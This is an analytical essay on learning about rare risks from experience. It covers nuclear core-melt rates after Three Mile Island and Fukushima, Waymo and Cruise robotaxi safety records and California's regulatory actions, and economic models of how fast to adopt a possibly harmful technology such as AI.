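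The NRC and the operators could act on such findings. In *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, a 1982 NRC notice, Novak estimated that changes already required after Three Mile Island and several near misses should deal with about 85 percent of the risk in the precursor study. The estimated rate of severe core damage fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years to 0.16 for 1980 and 1981. Minogue thought the rate had probably fallen, but that there were too few serious precursors to say by how much. Analysts later found fewer precursors, with only five in 1997, but Sattison warns that the methods changed too much for the counts to show a trend.

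A near miss helps other plants only if they hear about it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island reported that no clear warning had reached Three Mile Island's operators. The 52 most serious precursors work out at roughly one for every eight reactor-years, so a company with a single plant would learn slowly from its own experience, but through INPO it could also learn from other plants.

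### Counting core melts after Fukushima

The 1986 Chernobyl accident released far more radioactivity than Three Mile Island, but the reactor was a Soviet design that the Reactor Safety Study did not cover. Fukushima is a fairer test of the study because it had boiling-water reactors, a type the study covered. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the plant, and three of the reactors melted down.

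Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted ten core melts in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 1,450 reactor-years, with Fukushima counted as a single accident. Other reasonable ways of counting give very different rates. The figures by period below are approximate and assume 430 reactors operating each year from 1990 to 2011.

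| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All core melts, Fukushima counted once | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 |
| All core melts, Fukushima counted as three | 12 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Chernobyl and Fukushima only, by site | 2 | 14,500 | 1 in 7,250 |
| Chernobyl and Fukushima only, by reactor | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Core melts before 1990 | 9 | 5,000 | 1 in 550 |
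| Core melts from 1990 to 2011 | 1 | 9,500 | 1 in 9,500 |

Which row to use depends on the question. An insurer covering the loss of reactors should count all three at Fukushima, while someone estimating how often a region will need to be evacuated should count sites. Arithmetic mistakes can matter as much. Two months after Fukushima, Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche used the rate by reactor to argue in a French newspaper that a major accident in the European Union within 30 years was a statistical certainty. They multiplied the rate by 143 reactors and 30 years to get 1.22, but this is the expected number of accidents. The chance of at least one is about 71 percent.

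Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then asked how much Fukushima should change the estimated rate of core melts. They compared four models:

| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, with a prior from engineering studies | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | up 8% |
| Steadily changing rate | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times |
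| Recent years weighted more heavily | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 44 times |

The model with a prior combines calculation with experience. A 1990 NRC study had estimated roughly one severe accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque treated that estimate as if it were one observed accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Adding the ten real accidents and 14,500 real reactor-years gives 11 in 24,500, close to the figure in the table.

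They preferred the model that gives more weight to recent years, in which evidence loses almost a fifth of its weight each year. They argued that reactors run for decades under much the same operators and regulators, so an accident at one can expose weaknesses that others share. Evidence that waves above ten metres had struck the Fukushima area emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built but long before the accident, and neither the operator nor the Japanese regulator acted on it.

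That is a good reason to think one accident is evidence about other plants, but the 44-fold jump looks too large. (A factor of ten appears in the paper's abstract.) A rate of 1 in 510 implies 0.8 core melts a year among 433 reactors, and there were none in the next 13 years. A model that discounts old evidence so quickly will underestimate the risk after a long period without accidents and overestimate it after an accident.

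Because there have been few core melts, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted accidents of all sizes and measured them by cost. They collected 174 accidents, including some at mines and fuel factories, and added $6 million to the cost for each death. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell sharply between the 1970s and Chernobyl, then levelled off at 2 to 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one a year worldwide. After 1980 the median cost of these accidents fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the largest accidents became more extreme. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

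When one accident can cost more than all the others together, the average cost over a quiet period is a very poor guide to future costs. Wheatley and colleagues fitted a curve to the costs and estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. In a later summary based on 216 events, they changed that period to 60 to 150 years. The change suggests that such estimates are very uncertain, since there has been only one accident of that size.

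### Whether old accidents say much about new reactors

Some nuclear experts object that such statistics mix reactors that no longer exist with reactors that engineers have improved after every accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, operators trained on full simulators of their own control rooms. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem with firms that learn from their losses, but still find stable patterns. The Reactor Safety Study had warned against multiplying its rate by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because it expected later reactors to be safer.

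The record since Fukushima gives this objection some support. From 2012 to 2024, about 400 reactors added roughly 5,200 reactor-years, taking the world total to about 20,000, with no further core melt. If the old average of 1 in 1,450 still applied, the chance of no core melt in those years would be about 3 percent. Today's reactors are therefore probably safer than the historical average, but the rule of three puts the upper bound on the accident rate for those years at about 1 in 1,700, which is not much lower. Since 1990 there has been one accident in nearly 15,000 reactor-years. That is close to Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000, but with only one accident the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,000.

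The gap between calculation and experience is much wider for the newest designs. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE, cites the French company Areva's estimate of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR reactor. The physicist M.V. Ramana calls such estimates misleading. They may be right about the failures the designers considered, but checking Areva's estimate by the rule of three would take nearly 5 million reactor-years without a core-damage accident, which a fleet of 400 reactors would need 12,000 years to accumulate.

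Designers can still learn where to improve. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a later study using a large database of precursors, attributes 95 percent of the risk to causes outside the plant. It estimates that new designs focused on those causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years. In *Resilient design in nuclear energy*, Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues (2024) recommend also preparing for accidents with better ways to limit releases and more flexible evacuation plans, advice that remains sound even if the calculated rate is badly wrong.

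### The early commitment to light water

Operators can add a pump or retrain staff much more easily than they can change their type of reactor. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to sustain the chain reaction. The economist Robin Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this design won largely because it had a head start. The US Navy chose it for submarines and paid for much of its early development. When a civilian market appeared, manufacturers already knew how to build light-water reactors, and each sale taught them more. By the time rival designs were ready, light water was entrenched, even though many people thought some of the rivals were better.

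Cowan argues that learning by doing makes a choice of reactor design hard to reverse. Experience with one design lowers its costs and makes its faults better known, so the next buyer has good reason to choose it again. Nobody then gains the experience that would show whether another design is better. A country could still switch, but it would give up decades of knowledge for a reactor whose faults are mostly unknown.

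It is hard to say whether the early commitment to light water made reactors less safe, or by how much. Five of the ten core melts happened in gas-cooled or sodium-cooled reactors, but those were mostly early plants, and any design might have done badly at that stage. The alternatives have run for too few reactor-years to allow a fair comparison, partly because of that commitment.

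## What driverless miles reveal about safety

Operators of driverless cars can build up experience much faster than the owners of reactors. Each reactor adds only one reactor-year of experience a year, while a fleet of robotaxis (taxis with no driver) can cover millions of miles a week. Crashes are also common enough to count, and most do limited harm, so people can learn about safety without waiting for a rare disaster. The usual frontier index is miles driven with no human at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million of them by the end of June 2026. That is plenty for comparing its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but too few for comparing deaths, and not many of the miles were on freeways.

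### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three years later, two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they did no worse. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, treated each mile as a trial with the same tiny chance of a death. They looked for the distance n at which a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of a record without deaths:

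(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

The rule of three gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, but putting that many cars on the road already amounts to deploying them.

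The figure also assumes that nobody dies. After a single death, the same standard would require about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer still. If H is the human rate per mile and A is the improvement as a fraction, Kalra and Paddock's formula comes to

miles needed ≈ 6.2 × (1 − A) ÷ (A² × H),

where the 6.2 reflects 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement.

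| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than humans, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20 percent better than humans, allowing for failures | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so measuring a fleet's injury rate takes about a seventieth of the miles needed to measure its death rate. But the injury rate is a good substitute for the death rate only if the two rise and fall together. A car that rarely hits anything but sometimes fails badly at high speed could have a low injury rate and a high death rate.

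### Whether to wait for nearly perfect cars

If only wide use can supply that many miles, a regulator has to decide how safe the cars must appear before wide use begins. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the early policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the conditions they explored, and over 30 years in all of them. In some cases it saved hundreds of thousands.

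RAND explains that the user, not the model, supplies the figures for how quickly people will adopt the cars and how quickly the cars will improve. These figures matter a great deal because the direct gain from slightly better cars is small. About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10 percent safer, they would save about 350 of them. Savings of hundreds of thousands of lives must come mostly from the assumption that early use makes the cars better, and more common, sooner. If engineers could learn as much from simulation and from tests with a human ready to take over, far fewer people would die because of the wait.

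A regulator would also struggle to apply the 10 percent rule because, by the formula above, showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles. The decision would have to rest on other evidence. An early crash can also set the technology back. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes: one in 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and one in 2023 involving Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

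Still, the case for early use is stronger for robotaxis than for most technologies in this position, because the operator owns the cars and can change their software or take them off the road within a day.

### California's permits and the Cruise collision

California approves self-driving cars in stages instead of requiring proof of safety at the start. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately licenses companies to carry passengers. The DMV can consult the record from each stage before granting the next permit, and it can suspend a permit at any time.

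The DMV used that power against Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, and Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide that month.

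The DMV said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended at the first stop, and that they had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise accepted a consent order from the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for failing to report the crash fully.

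The missing seconds showed that the software could fail to recognise a person under the car, a fault that every car in the fleet probably shared. Without them, the crash was only a collision that another driver had caused and that few drivers could have avoided.

Regulators also depend on companies for mileage data. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate because no national rule requires operators to publish their miles. Of the companies they looked at, only Waymo published enough mileage data to do so.

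### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Waymo counted 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo also had 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison in the places where it drives.

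Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count each vehicle in a crash, since a collision between two cars is a crash for each of them. They raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be busy areas with more crashes.

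No single adjustment accounts for the result, though critics can reasonably question the adjustments. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human crash rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo also has 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates, and it makes no such allowance in that comparison.

Teoh and colleagues, working for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked the record differently. They read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. Over 50 million driverless Waymo miles through the end of 2024, they found 64 crashes that met or might have met this test. The crash rate was 68 percent lower than for human drivers, and the injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

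The two sources report similar reductions but different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use. Even against the overall human rate in the other study, about 1.5, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would be about 55 percent lower. The size of the reduction therefore depends on the benchmark, but it would be very hard to explain away all of it.

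Another objection to the comparison is that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were empty, so they had nobody inside to hurt. The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low" in a headline. The average driver is still the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis make its streets safer today, because robotaxis replace trips by all kinds of drivers. It is less useful for deciding whether Waymo has fixed the faults it could fix.

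### What turned up on freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had said that on freeways "the edge cases are different", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that by June 2026 the company had recorded at least 13 cases of its cars driving into closed freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. Waymo stopped freeway service in May, recalled 3,871 cars for a software change, and resumed it in July.

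Waymo's cars then entered closed lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which cites Waymo's filing with NHTSA. Three of these entries came after Waymo had tightened the limits on where its cars could drive. In a separate incident on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

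On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other cities too. The DMV had suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations in 2023, but it let Waymo's service on city streets continue. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) links the narrower order to rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, which let it restrict part of a fleet's operations.

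A good average is weak evidence of safety in a new condition that makes up a small share of the miles. Suppose 2 percent of Waymo's miles were driven in a new condition where its cars had injury crashes at ten times their usual rate. Its overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.79 per million miles, still 79 percent below the benchmark. But in the new condition, its cars would have injury crashes at nearly twice the rate of human drivers on city streets.

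The 11 entries would not have changed the average, because none caused a collision or an injury. They were near misses, like the precursors that the NRC studied at reactors. Their harmless outcome doesn't show that the risk is low. By the same method that gives 275 million miles, 11 entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 24 percent per entry, in places where people are working on foot.

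In its public statement, the DMV did not compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who also sometimes drive into closed lanes. The ban gives up some safety if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the rest of the freeway. That is possible, but Waymo has too few freeway miles to show it. But Waymo had already tried one fix that failed, and because its cars share software, they tend to make the same mistake. On a single day in May, seven of them drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Statistics that treat each mile as an independent trial will understate the danger of a shared fault.

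Wider use exposed other faults. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road, and the company recalled 3,791 cars. In May another Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic, but when passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer, it drove on and hit another car. Few testers would have thought of that sequence. But Waymo also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for driving past stopped school buses, a situation testers could have thought of without millions of miles on public roads.

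### Measuring software that keeps changing

Waymo pools many versions of its software in its safety record because, it says, splitting the miles between versions would leave too few for each. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would indeed need about 280 million miles to detect that a new version had 20 percent more injury crashes, by Kalra and Paddock's method. That is slightly more than all its driverless miles through June 2026. Quartz (2026) put its total at over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace the test would take well over a year, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then. But Waymo could detect a doubling of injury crashes after about 20 million miles, or roughly a month.

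Waymo therefore relies on other evidence to approve each version, including simulation. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such tests can cover a far larger number of dangerous situations than a fleet meets in a month, but only those that the engineers have thought to include and modelled well.

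Updates also let Waymo apply the lesson from one car's mistake to its whole fleet. It put new restrictions on all its cars the day one of them drove into a flood, whereas a human driver who does the same teaches other drivers very little. But an update may not fix the problem. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted at least five violations after that. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations NHTSA was examining had happened after the update.

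CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The DMV has not set a number of freeway miles. Its condition suits changing software better than a mileage target would, because Waymo can repeat the same tests on every new version. On 19 November, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars over the closed lanes but did not yet have a final fix.

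## Three economic models of how fast to adopt a risky technology

Waymo's trouble with closed lanes became known because regulators had let its cars onto freeways. In the past few years, economists have built models of how much early use to allow when a technology may prove harmful, mostly with AI in mind. The three models below lead to quite different recommendations, mainly because they assume that knowledge comes from different sources: the passing of time, use of the technology, or a trial with a limited number of users.

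### If time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, every sector using it suffers damage and would be better off switching back, but some can't.

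Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever come, given that none has come yet, and let λ be the rate at which it arrives if it is coming at all. Bayes' rule gives the rate of change of μ:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

This is a bad-news process, since each quiet year lowers μ a little. Acemoglu and Lensman set λ at 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. They start μ at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser harms. After t quiet years,

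μ = 0.2e^(−0.05t) ÷ [0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8],

which is about 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40.

A planner who cares about the whole economy then decides when each sector should switch. Let Q_O and Q_N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, growing at rates g_O and g_N. Let ρ be the discount rate, η the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and D the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the planner should switch a sector when

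Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μλ is the hazard, the current chance per year of the disaster, and the bracket is what a sector loses if it gets stuck. It loses the old technology's output for good, and each year it also suffers damage beyond what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − g turns a growing yearly amount into a present value.

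Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start out equally good, that half of the sectors using the new one would get stuck, and that D varies evenly from 1 to 5 across sectors. The discount rate is 4 percent, and the old technology grows at 2 percent a year. The new technology grows at 2.6 percent in one calibration and 3.8 percent in the other. After 20 years at the lower rate, the new technology is 13 percent better than the old one. That is enough for the least dangerous sectors, which need it to be about 11 percent better. A sector with D = 2 needs about 27 percent and should wait until roughly year 29, by which time the disaster looks less likely.

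The condition gives the following paths:

| Quiet years | Probability of disaster | Sectors using the new technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. It takes about 40 years to reach every sector in the slower calibration and almost 60 in the faster one.

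Part of this delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting gives up almost nothing in the early years. If it started 50 percent better and then grew at 2.6 percent, about 12 percent of sectors could switch at once under the same condition, and all of them could switch within 29 years.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

The faster technology enters its first sector after about 9 years instead of 18, because it pulls ahead of the old one sooner. From about year 22, however, it should be in fewer sectors than the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so damage in a stuck sector grows at the same rate as the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, net damage of 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows at 2.6 percent and 500 if it grows at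 3.8 percent. Faster growth also means that a few years' wait loses a smaller share of the technology's total benefit, because more of that benefit lies in the distant future, which the wait hardly affects.

This result holds within the model but is sensitive to the discount rate. It is strong in the calibration because 3.8 percent is so close to the discount rate of 4 percent. With a discount rate of 5 percent and nothing else changed, the order reverses, and the faster technology would reach all sectors after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. The argument for slowing down a fast-improving technology therefore applies to harms that are very large, hard to stop and likely to grow with the technology, but not to harms that people learn to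 contain within a few years.

### Taxes and limits by sector

Companies left to themselves adopt too early in this model because they count only the damage they bear themselves. In one example, each company bears the square root of the damage it causes, so a company that causes damage of 5 bears about 2.2. Full adoption then takes roughly 30 and 40 years in the two calibrations, compared with about 40 and almost 60 for the planner.

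A tax on use can close the gap. If P is the part of the damage that the company bears, the right yearly tax on a sector is

μλη × (D − P)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

The tax rises as the technology improves and falls as years without a disaster make one seem less likely. It eventually falls to zero if people learn faster than the technology grows (λ > g_N), which is the case in both calibrations.

The tax has to differ between sectors, and setting it that way takes a lot of information. A single tax delays adoption in every sector but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. This matters when the companies that would do the most damage bear the least of it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms, which might profit from AI-made disinformation that is disastrous for democracy.

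They therefore propose a "regulatory sandbox" by sector. Sectors with low potential damage may adopt freely, and the rest may not use the technology until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind always improves on no regulation, although combining it with a tax is better still. The regulator still has to know which sectors are dangerous. It is reasonable to expect this for harms people already understand, such as the failure of a power grid, and the European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI in a similar way. It is less reasonable when the mechanism of harm is unknown.

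A bigger difficulty is that learning in this model does not depend on use. In the slower calibration, no sector uses the technology for 18 years, yet μ falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That was true of much of the evidence on the K-12 bacterium, which came from specialists who had studied it for other reasons. But if people could learn only from use, μ would stay at 20 percent, and the adoption condition would hold back even the safest sectors until about year 37. The planner would probably do better to start a few of them earlier to gain information, a possibility Acemoglu and Lensman leave to future work.

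### If only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that society learns about harm by adopting the technology. His model has two periods. In each period, every unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The prior probability of harm is μ, and δ is the weight on period two relative to period one. If society adopts a share x of the technology in period one and it is harmful, society discovers the harm with probability x. Society therefore learns nothing if it adopts none of the technology, and is certain to learn whether it is harmful if it adopts all of it.

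Suppose first that society can reverse adoption. Full adoption in period one is worth b − μd on average. In period two society keeps a safe technology, which has probability 1 − μ, and drops a harmful one. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

This is at least zero, and full adoption is therefore worthwhile, when

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

Partial adoption is never better, because the expected loss from use and the chance of learning both rise in proportion to x. With b = 1, d = 3 and δ close to 1, society should adopt fully if the probability of harm is at most 50 percent. If it could learn nothing, the limit would be b/d, or 33 percent. When the probability is between those two limits, society accepts an expected loss in period one in return for information.

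If adoption is irreversible, society is stuck with x in period two even when the technology proves harmful. If no harm appears, it expands to full adoption, provided that the odds then look good enough. Adding up the possible outcomes gives a value of

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The last term is the value of learning. With probability μ the technology is harmful, with probability x people find out, and the discovery protects the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted it. Very low adoption rarely reveals the harm, and very high adoption leaves little to protect. Setting the slope to zero gives the best level of adoption in period one:

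x = [b − μd + δμ(d − b)]/[2δμ(d − b)].

With b = 1, d = 3, μ = 0.3 and δ close to 1, this is 0.7/1.2, or about 58 percent. (The January 2024 draft misprints both rules. Its formula for irreversible adoption would give 67 percent, and its limit for reversible adoption would allow any technology in this example, however likely the harm.)

These are the same odds and payoffs as in the two-period example at the start. There, an irreversible trial at one-tenth scale was worth 0.65 because it always showed whether the technology was harmful. In Gans's model, such a trial is worth 0.16 because it reveals a harmful technology only one time in ten. The best adoption level, 58 percent, is worth 0.30.

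The next table shows how much to adopt in period one for other probabilities of harm. The last column uses Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which Gans calls "lab learning". In that column, a laboratory has a 50 percent chance of finding the harm, regardless of how much society adopts.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
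|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 30 percent, the chance to learn makes a planner facing an irreversible choice more cautious, but at 35 percent it makes the planner bolder, because without any adoption nobody would find out whether the technology was safe. Irreversible adoption stops being worthwhile at about 38 percent, where the best level of adoption drops abruptly from about 41 percent to zero.

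The published version, Gans (2025), reaches the same overall conclusion, that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if society can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal Economic Policy's plain-language summary, applies this to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It argues that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it. This is correct within its scope, but the summary excludes existential risks and acknowledges that the argument is weaker when nobody can undo a rollout.

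Gans notes that testing before sale works well for drugs and buildings, where test results are a good guide to later outcomes, but less well when harm depends on how people adapt. For example, generative AI may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but over several years it may also give them new ways to learn. A short classroom experiment could detect the first effect but miss the second, and so delay a useful product.

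Gans also considers spending to limit harm in advance, such as on better cybersecurity or retraining for workers who lose their jobs. When society learns by use and can reverse adoption, this spending partly replaces learning, because discovering a harm is less valuable when the harm is smaller. He also wants governments to fund rival AI designs. Regulators could then switch to another design if the dominant one proved harmful, an option that buyers of light-water reactors largely lacked.

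*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper commentary, recommends small-scale experiments that show harms while people can still limit the damage. The advice is sensible but doesn't follow from Gans's formulas, in which the best amount of adoption is often 100 percent and rarely small. Large steps come out best because the chance of learning is proportional to use, so a trial with 1 percent of the population has only a 1 percent chance of exposing a harm. Real trials usually have a much better chance than that. In a country of 300 million, a drug trial with 3,000 patients can reveal a common side effect.

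### A trial release before approval

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, let small trials teach more than their share. A developer may release an AI system to a limited number of users in period one and to everyone in period two. The chance that the trial produces useful information is

(users/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users at which information becomes certain, and α is between 0 and 1. The smaller α is, the more a small trial teaches. If α is one half, a trial with a quarter of κ has a 50 percent chance of success, and one with a hundredth of κ has a 10 percent chance.

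Gans's assumption is the extreme case in which κ is the whole population and α is 1. In his irreversible example, with a 30 percent probability of harm, lowering α alone from 1 to 0.5 reduces the best level of adoption from 58 percent to 40 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 reduces it to about 11 percent. The case for small trials therefore depends on the shape of this curve, which nobody has measured for AI and which Guerreiro and colleagues do not estimate.

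The rule derived from the model has two stages. In the first, the regulator lets the developer release a system at once if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms to everyone, and otherwise limits the developer to a trial. In the second, the regulator looks at the trial's results and either approves full release or makes the developer withdraw the system. If the trial produces no information, beliefs don't change and the developer has to withdraw the system.

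To set the size of the trial, the regulator weighs the harm it may do against the value of a better decision later. Let C be the expected net loss per trial user. Let G be the expected gain per person in period two from being able to release the system only if the results are good. N is the population, and β is the weight on period two, with 1 − β on period one. The best number of trial users is

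κ × [αΛN/κ]^(1/(1−α)), where Λ = βG/[(1 − β)C],

or κ if the formula gives more than that.

Suppose a system brings each user a benefit of 1 but has a 45 percent chance of doing harm of 3 per user, and a successful trial reveals whether it is harmful. Then C is 0.45 × 3 − 1 = 0.35 and G is 0.55. If the two periods count equally, Λ is about 1.6. Take α as one half and κ as a tenth of the population. The bracket is then about 7.9, so the regulator should allow a trial on a tenth of the population. This trial is worth 0.55 − 0.035, or about 0.52 per person, compared with 0.20 for immediate full release. If only release to the whole population were certain to reveal whether the system is harmful, the best trial would cover about 62 percent of the population.

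The trial does little harm in this example because only its users add to the harm, while the whole population benefits from what is learned. This is the main advantage of trial release as a regulatory design, and it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Financial regulators already use trial releases. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite driverless-car programmes in the United States and Germany, and Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic voluntarily restricted the release of an AI model in April 2026.

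The rule has a weakness when release is hard to undo. Guerreiro and colleagues model irreversibility by setting β to zero, so that period two no longer counts. The regulator then approves any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbids the rest, without a trial in either case. But even an irreversible trial can be valuable if it stops the other 90 percent of the population from adopting something harmful. In Gans's irreversible example with a 35 percent probability of harm, this rule would forbid the technology, although the best choice is to adopt it partially and learn. With a 30 percent probability, the rule would approve full release, which is worth less than 58 percent adoption.

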